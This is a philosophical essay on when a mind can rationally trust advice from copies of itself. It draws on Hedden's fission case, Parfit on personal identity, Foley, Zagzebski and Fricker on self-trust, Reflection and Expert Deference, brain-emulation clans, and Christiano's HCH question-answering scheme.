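# When a mind can trust advice from copies of itself

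## What a copy of a mind is and what trusting its advice means

A copy of a mind is a second mind built from the first, so it starts out with the same memories, values and ways of reasoning. Philosophers have imagined such copies for more than fifty years, mostly to ask what it takes for a person to go on existing. The same cases also raise a question about trust. When a copy tells its original or another copy something, how good a reason does the listener have to believe it or act on it? Nobody has copied a person yet. Language models already run in many copies, with each session using the same trained parameters, but most of the arguments come from the older, imaginary cases.

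In *Time-Slice Rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden describes a woman called Pre who steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body and vaporises it, and at that moment two molecule-for-molecule duplicates appear, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Each seems to remember walking into the machine and has Pre's opinions, plans and habits of thought, including the bad ones. Philosophers call this fission, where one person is followed by two who are each continuous with the original.

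Now suppose a week passes. Pre was halfway through writing a biography, and both duplicates have continued it. Lefty spends the week in an archive in Los Angeles, then writes to Righty that the late letters are forgeries and that Righty should drop the chapter based on them. Righty has not seen the letters and has only a message from someone who shares her past up to a week ago.

### Exactly alike, but two

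Lefty and Righty are qualitatively identical when they arrive, but they are never numerically identical. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, explains the difference by imagining a perfect twin whose brain and body match his molecule for molecule. He and the twin are qualitatively identical because they have exactly the same qualities. But if the twin were killed, Chalmers would live on, so they are two people and not numerically identical. Lefty and Righty are also numerically two from the start, and their qualitative identity ends as soon as one sees Los Angeles and the other sees San Francisco. Until then, each is still an exact copy, meaning one that has had no experience the original lacks.

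The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry describes a case in which a person is duplicated and the original survives. A machine scans the person's complete state in one box and assembles a duplicate in a second, identical-looking box. Both wake up with the same apparent memories. Each concludes, for the same reasons, that she is the one who walked in, and one of them is wrong. A receiver who dismisses an adviser as "only the copy" may therefore be the copy herself, and her feeling of being the original is no evidence either way.

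Neither Lefty nor Righty has the other's experiences, and this is what separates them as far as knowledge goes. Derek Parfit, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, imagines sitting a physics exam with a device that lets him split his mind. For ten minutes each half works on a different calculation, and can find out how the other is getting on only by looking, as one might glance at a neighbour's desk. Then the halves reunite and he remembers doing both calculations. Lefty and Righty never reunite, so whatever Lefty found in the archive reaches Righty as testimony, meaning that she is told about it rather than remembering being there. How much that difference should matter to her is disputed.

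### Continuity, connectedness and branching

Unlike strangers, Lefty and Righty share a past. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) supplies much of the vocabulary for that relation. Some psychological links are direct, such as those between an experience and the later memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or different expressions of one lasting character trait. Psychological connectedness consists of these direct links, and it comes in degrees because they vary in number and strength. Psychological continuity is a chain of such links. A woman who cannot remember a certain day in her childhood is not connected to it by memory, but she has continuity of memory with it if every day since then she has remembered the day before.

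Connectedness usually fades slowly. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) thought that a person's links with herself in five minutes are not significantly closer than her links with herself in five days, and perhaps no closer than those with herself in five years, though they are closer than those with herself in fifty. If so, after a week each duplicate is about as connected to Pre as anyone is to the person she was last week. The week can still affect the duplicates' advice, because one afternoon in an archive can leave connectedness almost unchanged and yet determine which of the two knows about the letters.

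Unlike identity, continuity and connectedness can branch. Lefty and Righty can both be continuous with Pre, but they can't both be Pre, because then they would be the same person, and they plainly are not. They are linked only through Pre, and as Hedden points out about fission in general, they need not be continuous with each other. Righty does not remember Lefty's week, and Lefty's new intentions do not lead to anything Righty does.

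Parfit's best-known conclusion comes from a branching case called My Division, in which surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of a different identical brother. He would survive if they moved the whole brain into one brother. People have survived the destruction of half their brain, so he would also survive if the surgeons moved one half and the other half perished. If both transplants succeed, his relation to each resulting person is the same as if the other half had perished, so it lacks nothing that ordinary survival contains. Yet he cannot be both people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other. Parfit thinks the best description is that he is neither, and that this matters little. He compares someone who regards division as nearly as bad as death to someone who thinks that taking a drug that would double his years of life amounts to dying.

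On this argument, what matters in survival is continuity and connectedness, not identity. *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* (Parfit, 1976) states the difference formally. This relation can hold between one person and many and admits of degrees, while identity is one-to-one and all-or-nothing. The conclusion is about what a person has reason to care about, and nothing about belief follows from it without a further step. Pre might rationally care about Lefty's future as she would about her own, but Righty might still be foolish to take Lefty's word about the letters.

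The main theories of personal identity differ over who, if anyone, Pre has become. On bodily theories, a person lasts as long as her body, brain or living organism does. The machine vaporised Pre's, so she is dead and both duplicates are new people. On psychological theories, a person survives as whoever inherits her mental life in the right way. That seems to make both duplicates Pre, so these theories need an amendment. The more common amendment is that a person survives only if she has no rival successor. Neither duplicate is then Pre, although either alone would have been, provided that a scan counts as the right way to inherit a mind. David Lewis and others held instead that there were two people all along, who shared a single body until the machine separated them. On further-fact theories, identity is something beyond bodily and psychological continuity, perhaps having the same soul.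 Pre might then be Lefty, Righty or neither, and examining the two women could not reveal which.

Philosophers have not converged on any of these views. In the 2020 poll behind PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 44% of respondents accepted or leaned towards a psychological view, 19% a biological one and 15% a further-fact view. Asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 35% chose survival and 40% chose death. The public may be more willing to count duplicates as one person. In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri gave 50 people in the United States a story about a man called Derek who uses a teletransporter on Earth. One figure steps out on Venus and hugs his wife, and another steps out on Mars and hugs his mother. 70% preferred the description that Derek hugged both, though only 56% ticked both planets when then asked where he was. In a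 later experiment with 154 people, 80% judged that Derek had fetched his shirt from Venus and his trousers from Mars, and their answers did not detectably differ whether the figures stayed there for a second, an hour or a week.

Many people, then, would probably say that Lefty and Righty are the same woman. That would not help Righty much with her letter, because whether or not they are the same woman, Righty has not seen the archive and Lefty has the same training and blind spots as she does. All sides can agree about what each duplicate remembers, has seen and is good at, and Hedden argues from this that we can work out what Lefty ought to believe without first settling who is Pre.

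### Factual and practical advice

Trusting a copy here means treating the fact that she believes or says something as a reason to believe it. This is epistemic trust, and it comes in degrees. Suppose Righty thinks there is a 50% chance that the letters are forged, and Lefty reports that she is 90% sure they are. If Righty moves to 90% because that is Lefty's degree of belief, she defers to Lefty. If she moves to 65%, she trusts Lefty only partly. She could also give the report no weight as evidence and treat it as a prompt to examine the letters herself.

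Lefty gave Righty factual advice (about what is true) when she said the letters are forgeries, and practical advice (about what to do) when she said Righty ought to drop the chapter. The reliability of the forgery claim depends on whether Lefty is competent, well placed and honest. Her values affect it only indirectly, by influencing which boxes she opened and what she thought worth reporting. The recommendation depends directly on her values. An adviser who would rather finish a short book than risk a late one will say that the chapter should go, but someone who agrees with her about every letter in the archive may have good reason to keep the chapter and rewrite it.

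Writing about everyday advice, Psyche's *Recognise the point of giving advice and you can do it better* similarly says that the question is what the advisee should do, and that the advisee stays responsible for the decision. Tufts Magazine's *Advice for the Advisor* adds that good advice must consider the other person's needs, circumstances and values. An ordinary adviser must find out what those values are. Lefty seems to have a great advantage in having started with Righty's values, but their circumstances have differed since the moment they arrived.

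### What Righty may have to assume

Righty, the receiver, may need to make as many as five assumptions before she relies on Lefty, the adviser. Any one of them can be false while the others are true.

- Pre was reliable. If Pre was a poor judge of forgeries, a perfect scan of her yields two poor judges of forgeries. This raises the question of what entitles a mind to trust its own faculties in the first place, and whether the entitlement stretches to another mind that merely began with the same ones.

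- The copying was faithful. In Hedden's story the match is exact because Hedden stipulates it. Righty has no such guarantee, and a slightly botched Lefty might feel just as sure of being a good copy. Can a receiver recognise a faithful copy from what it says and does? And if the copy is faithful, can the receiver prove that the reasoning they share is sound?

- Lefty is sincere. Having the same values does not give two people the same interests. Parfit notes that if he divided, each of the resulting people would most want to write the book he had been planning, and it would be pointless for both to write it. He also imagines the two competing to elope with someone who wants only one companion. Lefty, who has a biography of her own to finish, might be glad to see Righty's lose a chapter. The question is when copies have a motive to mislead each other, and whether Righty can judge Lefty's honesty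 by consulting her own.

- Lefty's errors are not all Righty's own. If Pre had a mistaken idea of how her subject formed his capitals, both duplicates have it, and Righty would find Lefty's reasoning about the letters convincing for a bad reason. Error correlation is the degree to which two advisers are wrong on the same questions in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). How close to 1 do copies come, and how much is their agreement worth when they come close? There is also the opposite case to explain, in which two minds that started out the same arrive at different answers.

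- Lefty has not changed in ways that matter. Divergence is the growth of differences between copies in evidence, skill or values after copying, and Righty cannot simply wish it away, because a Lefty who had learned nothing since New York would have nothing to tell her. The question is which changes make an adviser more worth hearing and which make her less so. It has to be asked separately for the two kinds of advice, since a change of values that leaves Lefty's judgement of handwriting intact could still spoil her recommendation about the chapter. Over a week such a change may be unlikely. Parfit pictures the products of his division living at opposite ends of the Earth for many years, then meeting on a tennis court and failing to recognise each other.

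## The view that trust in oneself extends to one's copies

Righty relies on her own judgement of manuscripts every working day, and Lefty's judgement began as an exact copy of hers, so it seems odd for her to rely on one and ignore the other. Philosophers have made a similar argument about ordinary people, who are much less alike than the two duplicates. They disagree about whether it works for strangers, and the reasons it might fail there help clarify what it can show about copies.

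### Why everyone has to trust themselves

Suppose Righty wants to find out whether her memory is reliable. She can compare what she remembers of a letter with a photograph of it, but then she relies on her eyesight. She can check her eyesight by asking a colleague what the photograph shows, but then she relies on her hearing and reasoning to understand the answer. Any argument that a person's faculties as a whole are reliable has to use some of those same faculties, a problem philosophers call epistemic circularity.

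René Descartes ran into the problem in the seventeenth century. He argued that he could trust whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly because a good God would not deceive him, but he relied on clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists. Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), thinks that more recent attempts fail in the same way. Donald Davidson, for example, argued that our simplest beliefs must be about whatever causes them, so that our beliefs could not be largely false. Foley replies that this is an intricate philosophical argument, and someone who wonders whether her reasoning is reliable has to wonder about it there too. (Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, sets a related limit on what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.)

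Because any remotely normal life requires self-trust, Foley doesn't conclude that we should stop believing things. He asks what a person should believe if she wants her beliefs to be accurate, comprehensive and safe from her own criticism. Elizabeth Fricker (2014) summarises his answer in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*. The person should reflect on how she forms her beliefs and correct whatever she finds wrong. If she ends up with a coherent picture of the world that includes an account of how she came to know it, she has done all she can and her beliefs are rational. They could still be false, since a brain kept alive in a vat and fed illusions could reflect just as carefully and arrive at an equally coherent picture.

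Linda Zagzebski (2013), in *Self-trust and the natural desire for truth*, divides self-trust into two parts: assuming that one's faculties are generally reliable, and actually relying on them. A person can consider another source reliable without relying on it, as when she thinks a newspaper is reliable but never reads it. But she must rely on her own faculties to believe anything. Zagzebski adds that checking beliefs with those same faculties is circular but still worthwhile, because many beliefs fail the check.

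### From oneself to other people

Fricker sets out Foley's distinction between three attitudes to other people's opinions. An epistemic egotist never takes anyone's word for anything. An egoist takes a person's word only when she has evidence that the person is reliable on the matter. A universalist treats anyone's belief as a reason to share it, even if she knows nothing else about the person, unless she has evidence against the belief or the believer. If a stranger at a bus stop says that the next bus is not coming, the egotist keeps waiting, the egoist asks how the stranger knows, and the universalist starts walking. Fricker considers pure egotism close to incoherent. Whatever someone knows is true, so an egotist who admits that the stranger knows the bus is not coming has already accepted that it is not coming.

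Foley defends a form of universalism. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can defend their own faculties without using them, but everybody relies on them anyway.
2. By using her faculties, a person learns that other people have much the same ones, and that they took many of their beliefs from the same sources as she did.
3. She therefore has no general reason to think herself more reliable than they are.
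4. If she trusts herself and gives their opinions no weight, she is inconsistent.
5. She should therefore give other people's opinions some trust by default, and withdraw it when she has particular evidence against them.

She discovers the second step. A person who lived among creatures with quite different minds would not be under this pressure. Fricker points out that, on this account, similarity creates pressure only once the person knows about it.

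Zagzebski accepts the general idea but doubts that shared sources give it much support. Someone might get 90% of her beliefs from an unreliable group and still be reliable herself, because its members happened to pass on mostly their true beliefs. Zagzebski relies on shared faculties instead, and tries to argue the egoist out of egoism in stages. A person who starts by trusting only her own powers will find, by using them, that some other people are reliable, just as she finds out that grass will grow. She is then permitted to believe them, and if she sees no reason not to, she ought to.

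So far this is still egoism, because she has waited for evidence before trusting others. But she trusted herself without evidence, and had to, since she couldn't collect any without trusting herself. She trusted her own conscientious effort to get at the truth. Other people make the same effort with similar abilities, and Zagzebski thinks the egoist has no basis for demanding evidence of their reliability when she never demanded it of herself. The egoist can agree that others are just as reliable and still rely only on herself, but then, according to Zagzebski, she values her own faculties more than the truth.

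Foley thinks that reasonable trust in one's current opinions also gives one a basis for deciding how far to trust one's past and future selves. The chapter *Past Opinion and Current Opinion* (2001) describes what he calls the diary problem, in which a person reads a record of what he believed five years ago and wonders whether the fact that he believed those things gives him any reason to change his mind now. The earlier self is like another person in that its authority is open to question.

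### Fricker's two tests

Fricker agrees that nobody can avoid epistemic circularity, and that we are entitled to use our faculties because we have no alternative. She denies that this commits anyone to trusting other people. A person can use her faculties with no opinion about whether they are reliable, or even while doubting it. Fricker therefore tests two versions of the argument, one for people who believe they are reliable and one for people who merely rely on themselves.

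For people who believe they are reliable, Fricker accepts the principle that if certain features explain a person's reliability, anyone else with those features is very probably reliable too. Someone who knows that her school taught her chemistry well can trust another former pupil about chemistry. But she has to find out which features matter and who has them, and Fricker thinks that being human is not enough. Basic human equipment makes people reliable about dull matters, such as whether there is a table in front of them. What they bother to tell each other is usually less obvious, like what happened at an important meeting or which laptop is the best value, and their reliability then depends on how careful and well trained they are. A shared upbringing is a better sign than shared humanity, but it supports trusting one's old schoolmates, not a stranger at the bus stop. Often the comparison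 with oneself is irrelevant. A patient can trust her doctor because the doctor went to an excellent medical school, though the patient could not diagnose anything herself.

For people who merely rely on themselves, the argument needs a rule that like cases should be treated alike. Fricker illustrates the rule with a teacher who is unsure whether stealing from the stationery cupboard deserves punishment. If she punishes one child, fairness requires her to punish the other children who stole, even if punishing the first was a mistake. By the same rule, someone who trusts her own faculties, with or without good reason, would have to trust similar faculties in others.

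Fricker rejects this rule for beliefs. She imagines fleeing from a predator when the only way across a ravine is a rotten-looking bridge. If she crosses it and survives, she can still consistently refuse to cross other rotten-looking bridges when nothing is chasing her. Likewise, we have to rely on our own faculties but not on a stranger's. The teacher may owe the children equal treatment, and we may owe other people respect, but that is not evidence that what they believe is true.

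Fricker thinks Zagzebski offers only this second version. That seems a little unfair, because Zagzebski's believer not only relies on herself but also assumes that she is reliable, and the first version starts from that assumption. The objection about training and care is the stronger one against Zagzebski, though she partly allows for it by requiring equal trust only when other things are equal, including how conscientious people are. The real disagreement is about people we know almost nothing about. Fricker seems to be right about specialised questions, because Righty can infer very little about whether someone can spot a forged letter from knowing that they have eyes, a memory and a wish to get things right.

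### What changes with a copy

Almost none of that last objection applies when the other person is a copy. Lefty steps out of the machine with Righty's human faculties, training, carefulness and years of looking at this one man's handwriting, so she has whatever features make Righty reliable. Righty doesn't have to know which features those are, which matters because people often can't say why they are good at something.

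The bridge example also changes if the second bridge is an exact duplicate of the first. Someone who has just crossed the first safely then has good reason to expect the second to hold. But her reason is that the first bridge held, and a rule about treating like cases alike adds nothing to it, so Fricker's objection to the rule still applies. If Righty had no view about whether she was a good judge of manuscripts, learning that Lefty judges them the same way would give her no reason to believe Lefty. This probably makes little practical difference, since Righty remembers Pre's career and can see how often Pre was right.

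Because of that record, egoists and universalists can also agree that Righty has reason to trust Lefty. An egoist wants evidence that Lefty is reliable, and Righty has a lifetime of it. She knows more about how competent Lefty was a week ago than most people ever know about their doctor's competence. The diary problem supports the same conclusion. Suppose Pre's old notebooks record that one of the early letters is genuine, and Righty has forgotten why Pre thought so. If she accepts the note because Pre was careful, she can't easily dismiss Lefty's report, which comes from someone with the same habits who has seen the documents more recently.

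All this assumes that Righty knows she is dealing with a copy. She needs evidence that the machine copied Pre accurately and that the letter came from Lefty, and she can get it only by ordinary observation and inquiry. Fricker's demand for evidence therefore still applies to whether Righty is dealing with Lefty, though no longer to whether a person like Lefty would be reliable.

Righty also has to infer Lefty's beliefs from Lefty's letter. Fricker separates trust in what people believe from trust in what they assert, because speakers can lie. Righty's trust in herself gives her little guidance about whether Lefty is lying. Righty's memory can mislead her, but not out of self-interest, whereas Lefty has her own book to finish and could lie for its sake.

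Even when Righty knows that Lefty is a copy and is sincere, the argument supports trusting Lefty only as much as she trusts herself, and sometimes that means distrusting both equally. If Pre always underestimated how long archive work takes, Righty should distrust Lefty's estimates of it as much as her own.

Equal trust also does not mean that Righty should become more confident when she and Lefty agree. Suppose Righty examines a letter and becomes 80% sure that it is a forgery. If she had been ill and sent Lefty instead, consistency would require her to give Lefty's verdict the same weight, so she would again be about 80% sure. If both examine the letter and think it is a forgery, the argument gives her no reason to go above 80%, because it only covers how much to trust each of them separately. Zagzebski makes a related point that if a million people all got a belief from one person, their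 believing it may be no better a reason than one person's believing it. Lefty and Righty reached their verdicts separately, but with habits they both got from Pre. How much the second verdict adds depends on how correlated their errors are.

### Emulations that trust their own kind

Writers on brain emulation have made more ambitious use of trust between copies. An emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would, and like other software it could be copied easily. Nobody has made one, so their claims about emulations are forecasts.

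In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Members could rely on one another because every copy of a saved emulation starts with the same motives and loyalties. An organisation could put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software directly, and then run any number of further copies from the same saved state. Members would agree to be deleted after a short time and replaced by fresh copies, to stop their values drifting apart.

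This fits the principle that Fricker accepts, with the whole saved state as the relevant feature. The evidence comes from testing other copies, so it depends very little on trust in oneself. An outsider who ran the tests would have the same reason to trust the next copy as the copies have to trust each other. Because the tests are for loyalty, a copy that passes them will probably not betray the group, but it may still be wrong about a forged letter.

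One of Shulman's examples concerns believing what a copy says. Two states distrust each other, and each has a government made up of copies of a different person. They want a treaty restricting dangerous technology, but neither would believe the other's inspectors. So they send joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, and any member can raise the alarm independently. The teams' messages are short and public, which leaves no room for codes, and the inspectors regularly return to their saved states so that they can't carry off either side's secrets. Each government can believe the report because copies of its own members were on the team.

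The economist Robin Hanson doubts that shared values would achieve so much. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he argues that minds with perfectly matching values can still coordinate badly, and that contracts and property rights would provide most of the gains more cheaply. Copies that adapt to different tasks may also develop different values, which could be expensive to detect and remove. Replacing copies before their values drift avoids this but limits how much they can adapt and learn, so Shulman's copies are most trustworthy as advisers when they have had the least time to learn.

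Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, predicts that brain emulations would trust their clans, meaning all the copies of one original human, more than people today trust their families or identical twins. Clans would borrow money together, share legal liability and bargain over wages as a unit. They might also coach their members through a voice in the head, using statistics about how similar copies had fared, although this would help less in work teams with peculiar cultures.

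His purest case of trust in a copy is a device he calls a safe. Suppose Ann knows a trade secret that makes a deal worth signing, and Bob won't sign without hearing it. Each makes a short-lived copy of themselves, and the two copies go into a sealed computation that can send out only one bit. Ann's copy tells Bob's copy the secret, and Bob's copy answers yes or no. If the answer is yes, Bob has good reason to think he would have agreed if he had known what Ann knows. The safe doesn't protect him against a persuasive but wrong argument, because it would have persuaded him too.

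Hanson also sees a danger in this trust. He expects favouritism within clans to cause more trouble than favouritism within families does now, and thinks it could make professional experts less reliable, so that emulations would depend on them less. To stay united, clans would also discourage their members from arguing with each other. That may be good for the clan, but it removes one way for a member to find out whether she is wrong.

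### HCH, or asking copies who ask copies

In 2016 Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, proposed a scheme that relies more on copies' answers than on their loyalty. A person has a machine that answers questions by working out exactly what she would say if she had the same machine. In effect, she consults copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies. Christiano called the scheme HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". He used it to describe what an AI system might approximate if it learned to imitate a person with such helpers.

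Suppose Righty uses a machine like this to check Lefty's claim. The copy at the top of the tree gets scans of the late letters and an hour to decide whether they are forgeries. That is far too little time, so she divides the question. She asks one copy whether the handwriting matches letters that everyone accepts as genuine, and another whether the late letters mention anything their supposed author could not have known at the time.

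The copy with the handwriting compares the capital letters with what she remembers of the man's habits and reports that they don't match. The copy with the dates splits her question further. She asks one copy to list the events the letters mention, then asks others when each event became public. The list shows that a letter dated 2 May congratulates a couple on their engagement, but another copy replies that the couple announced it in June. The copy with the dates reports this up the tree. With two reports against the letters, the copy at the top answers that they are probably forgeries. No copy worked for more than an hour or saw more than her own piece of the problem, but a larger tree could put millions of hours into one question. Christiano's definition doesn't limit the tree's depth, so any real version would need to cap the depth or the number of questions.

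Copies suit this arrangement because the person at the top doesn't have to vet her helpers. They share her goals, and she knows how they will understand a question and what they will think worth mentioning.

The same fact produces the main objection. If Pre was wrong about the capitals, the copy who checks the handwriting is wrong too, and if the copy at the top asks another for a second opinion, that copy will make the same mistake. A majority vote among a hundred copies would catch slips due to tiredness or bad luck, but not a mistake they all share. The copies also overlook whatever Pre would overlook. If it would never occur to Pre that an author might have misdated his own letter, no copy in the tree will ask about it.

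Defenders of HCH can reply that people don't make the same mistakes on every version of a question. A copy judging forty letters in an hour will rely on what she thinks she knows about the capitals, but a copy whose only task is to describe the capitals in the undisputed letters will lay them out and may notice that the writer made them in two ways. The copy at the top can also ask others to look for errors in a report instead of repeating the work. The tree can therefore correct a mistaken belief if the person would recognise the mistake when shown it by itself.

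This is a good reply for mistakes of that kind. It doesn't help when the fault is in how the person checks things, because every copy checks in the same way. The tree is then a very large version of Righty testing her memory against her eyesight. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, discusses a similar difficulty with prejudice. A prejudiced person may not notice her prejudice even after reflecting as carefully as she can, and a community that shares it will make things worse. Zagzebski observes that the responses of people outside the community are what most often reveal biases, and argues that self-trust commits a community to trusting other communities. Righty might do better to send one scan to a rival biographer to find out about the capitals.

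## The view that a copy is one informant among others

Hedden thinks a person should treat her own past and future opinions just as she treats other people's. On this view, Righty's trust in herself is not a special kind of trust that the argument from self-trust can extend to Lefty. Righty should ask what she would ask about any informant, which is what evidence Lefty has and how well Lefty judges it. Their shared past matters only if it helps answer those questions.

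### Rules that ignore who is who

Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches to a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who each favour a different interpretation do not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. On this view, if the physicists shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too. Hedden offers this in place of the more obvious explanation, that people have to agree with themselves over time but needn't agree with anyone else.

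He calls his theory time-slice rationality, where a time-slice is a person at one moment. Its first thesis, Synchronicity, is that what someone ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what she believes at other times. Her past can still matter indirectly, for instance by leaving her with memories. The second, Impartiality, is that her beliefs about her own past and future opinions should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's opinions.

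One argument for Synchronicity is that being rational means believing what is sensible from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. Hedden's other argument uses fission and supports both theses. Suppose that before Pre steps into the machine, someone tells her what Lefty will believe about the late letters. If a person should adopt the opinions she herself will hold later, Pre has to work out whether she will be Lefty, which means choosing between the bodily, psychological and further-fact theories before she can form a view about handwriting. Hedden thinks this is plainly wrong, because Pre needs to know what Lefty will have seen and whether Lefty will think clearly about it, and she can't learn either from a theory of personal identity.

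Facts about identity can still be evidence, as when Righty discovers that two anonymous reports came from the same person. Hedden also rejects replacing identity with psychological connectedness, because how strongly Pre is connected to Lefty is no more evidence about the letters than whether they are the same person.

### Deferring to a later self

The rule that would send Pre off to study personal identity is called Reflection. Bas van Fraassen proposed it in 1984:

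P0(H | P1(H) = n) = n

P0 is a person's degree of belief now, P1 is her degree of belief at some later time, H is any claim, and the vertical bar means "given that". If Pre supposes that she will be 90% sure tomorrow that the letters are forgeries, on that supposition she should be 90% sure today. Hedden agrees that this is often good advice. For example, someone who learns that she will be optimistic about her health once she has read her blood test results should be optimistic already.

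But the rule fails in ordinary cases. A man going out drinking may know that at midnight he will believe he can drive home safely, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. A woman eating cereal may know that in ten years she won't remember today's breakfast, but she shouldn't be unsure now about what she is eating. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six kinds, one of which involves a change of standards. For example, an agnostic is considering a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe, and she expects to leave 90% sure that God exists. Whether this should affect her belief now depends on whether she thinks the university would teach her to notice evidence or to misjudge it.

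Several philosophers have therefore added an exception: people should defer to their later selves unless they expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence. Hedden thinks this modified rule is on the right lines but too narrow. It covers only the future, although someone who learns that she believed ten years ago that she was eating cereal should now believe that she was. It also covers only oneself, although people have the same reason to believe a weather forecaster. He replaces it with a rule he calls Expert Deference:

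P_you(H | A is an expert and P_A(H) = n) = n

An expert in this sense is anyone you believe has strictly more evidence than you and evaluates it rationally. Reflection is good advice when you can expect your later self to be an expert.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for Hedden's examples. The forecaster doesn't know what you had for lunch, and your self of ten years ago lacks the evidence you have gathered since, so neither has strictly more evidence than you do. The rule is more useful if "more evidence" means more evidence about the question at hand. Righty's case also requires this reading, since Lefty knows nothing about Righty's week in San Francisco.

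### Applying the rule to a copy

If Righty learned nothing in San Francisco about the letters, Lefty has all of Righty's evidence about them, plus whatever Lefty learned from a week in the archive. As long as Righty believes that Lefty judged that evidence rationally, she should move to Lefty's 90%.

If Lefty has less evidence than Righty, her opinion adds nothing. Suppose she writes on the first day, before visiting the archive, that the chance of forgery is 50%. Righty already has all the evidence behind that opinion. For the same reason, under Hedden's rule an exact copy is never an expert relative to the mind she was copied from. This is a weakness in the rule, because an exact copy might still have had more time to think. The copies in Christiano's tree know no more than the person who asks them, but they can work through problems that she has no time for. The rule doesn't cover them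 because it is meant for ideally rational people, who have already drawn every conclusion their evidence supports.

Each copy will often have evidence the other lacks. Suppose Righty has interviewed the subject's daughter, who remembers him writing the letters. Pre thought there was a 50% chance of forgery. The archive alone raises Lefty to 90%, and the interview alone lowers Righty to 25%. Neither copy should defer to the other, but Righty can combine the two pieces of evidence. The archive multiplies the odds of forgery by nine and the interview divides them by three, so even odds become three to one, or 75%. This assumes that whatever might make the archive misleading is unrelated to whatever might make the daughter's memory misleading.

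Righty can do this sum only because she knows that Lefty started from Pre's 50%, as she did. If a stranger told her "90%", she couldn't tell whether the stranger had found strong evidence or was just suspicious of every document.

Shared starting points also help with Hedden's proof that his rule follows from the laws of probability. Suppose that finding either an anachronism in the text or a modern ink would have made Lefty 90% sure. Righty doesn't know which one Lefty found, but she would be 90% sure if she learned of either one. She should therefore be 90% sure when she learns only that Lefty found one or the other. In general, if E1 and E2 exclude each other, and P(H | E1) and P(H | E2) both equal n, then P(H | E1 or E2) equals n.

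The proof assumes that the adviser and receiver respond to evidence in the same way, and that the receiver knows what that way is. Hedden admits that his assumptions are very strong. To apply the proof to strangers, he relies on Uniqueness, the thesis that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of opinions, so all ideally rational people respond to it alike. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, calls this thesis highly controversial at best. The proof doesn't need Uniqueness for copies, because Lefty and Righty both have Pre's ways of responding to evidence, whether or not other ways would have been equally rational. So Hedden's rule, which he designed to give copies no special treatment, may be easier to defend for copies than for anyone else. Righty must still believe that Pre's ways were rational, though, which the copying doesn't show.

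Righty may also suspect that Lefty is more confident than the evidence warrants. Briggs offers a correction for people who only partly trust their future selves. If you expect to hold degree of belief r, you should now adopt r − D, where D is the amount by which you expect r to overstate what your evidence will support. In Briggs's example, you are 90% sure that a magician, Persi, knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that you will end up certain that he does. If you suppose that he will leave you certain of heads, you should be 95% sure of heads on that supposition, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guesses correctly.

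The same arithmetic works for another person's opinion. Suppose Lefty is 90% sure, and Righty thinks there is an 80% chance that the archive supports that figure and a 20% chance that it supports only 50%. The expected overstatement is 0.2 × 0.4, or 8 percentage points, so Righty should be 82% sure. But she has to estimate the overstatement using her own view of what the evidence supports. If she and Lefty share Pre's mistake about the man's capitals, she won't correct for any overstatement it causes.

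### How the receiver identifies her adviser

Philosophers have since found that a receiver should not always defer to an adviser, even one who is rational and better informed, because it can matter how the receiver identifies her.

Suppose the machine makes ten copies of Pre. The late letters are either all forgeries or all genuine, and everyone starts out thinking the two equally likely. Each copy tests the ink of a different letter. The test is positive for 70% of forgeries and 30% of genuine letters, so a copy with a positive result becomes 70% sure of forgery and a copy with a negative result becomes 30% sure. If Righty, who has tested nothing, hears only that the fourth copy is 70% sure, she should be 70% sure too.

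Now suppose she hears instead that the most suspicious copy, chosen by lottery if several tie, is 70% sure. This should raise her confidence only from 50% to about 51%, because even if all the letters were genuine, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the ten tests came out positive.

Suppose the fourth copy is also the most suspicious one. Righty can then be right to defer to her as "the fourth copy" but wrong to defer to her as "the most suspicious copy", because she knows that she is the fourth but not that she is the most suspicious. If she found out, her own confidence would drop to about 51%. Roughly, then, a receiver should defer to an adviser under a description that the adviser can recognise as her own.

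Selective reporting could matter a good deal to anyone with many copies. If the copies write home only when they find something wrong, the receiver will nearly always get an alarming letter, and she should treat it as news from whichever copy was alarmed. The problem doesn't arise when Righty has only one copy in the archive and that copy would have written no matter what she found.

### Memory and a message from oneself

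Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, argues against the idea that remembering is a way of hearing from an earlier self, which might seem to follow if Righty should treat her past opinions like anyone else's. In his example, a detective works out from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later he tells the chief of police, without going back over the clues. Whether the detective's belief is justified still depends on how good the clues are. The chief has never seen them, so whether his belief is justified depends on his reasons for trusting the detective.

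Years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion when he reads in his old diary that it was Plum. Barnett thinks the detective is now in the chief's position and needs a reason to trust whoever wrote the diary, even though he wrote it himself.

Barnett argues that the detective's new belief can be better than the reasoning behind the entry, even if he is responsible for what he wrote. In a case called Two Entries, you came to believe one thing years ago for good reasons and another for bad reasons, and you wrote both in your diary along with the reasons. You have since forgotten all of it. Today you read the two conclusions but not the reasons. Because you can see no difference between the entries, it would be arbitrary to believe one and doubt the other, even though the bad reasoning was your own.

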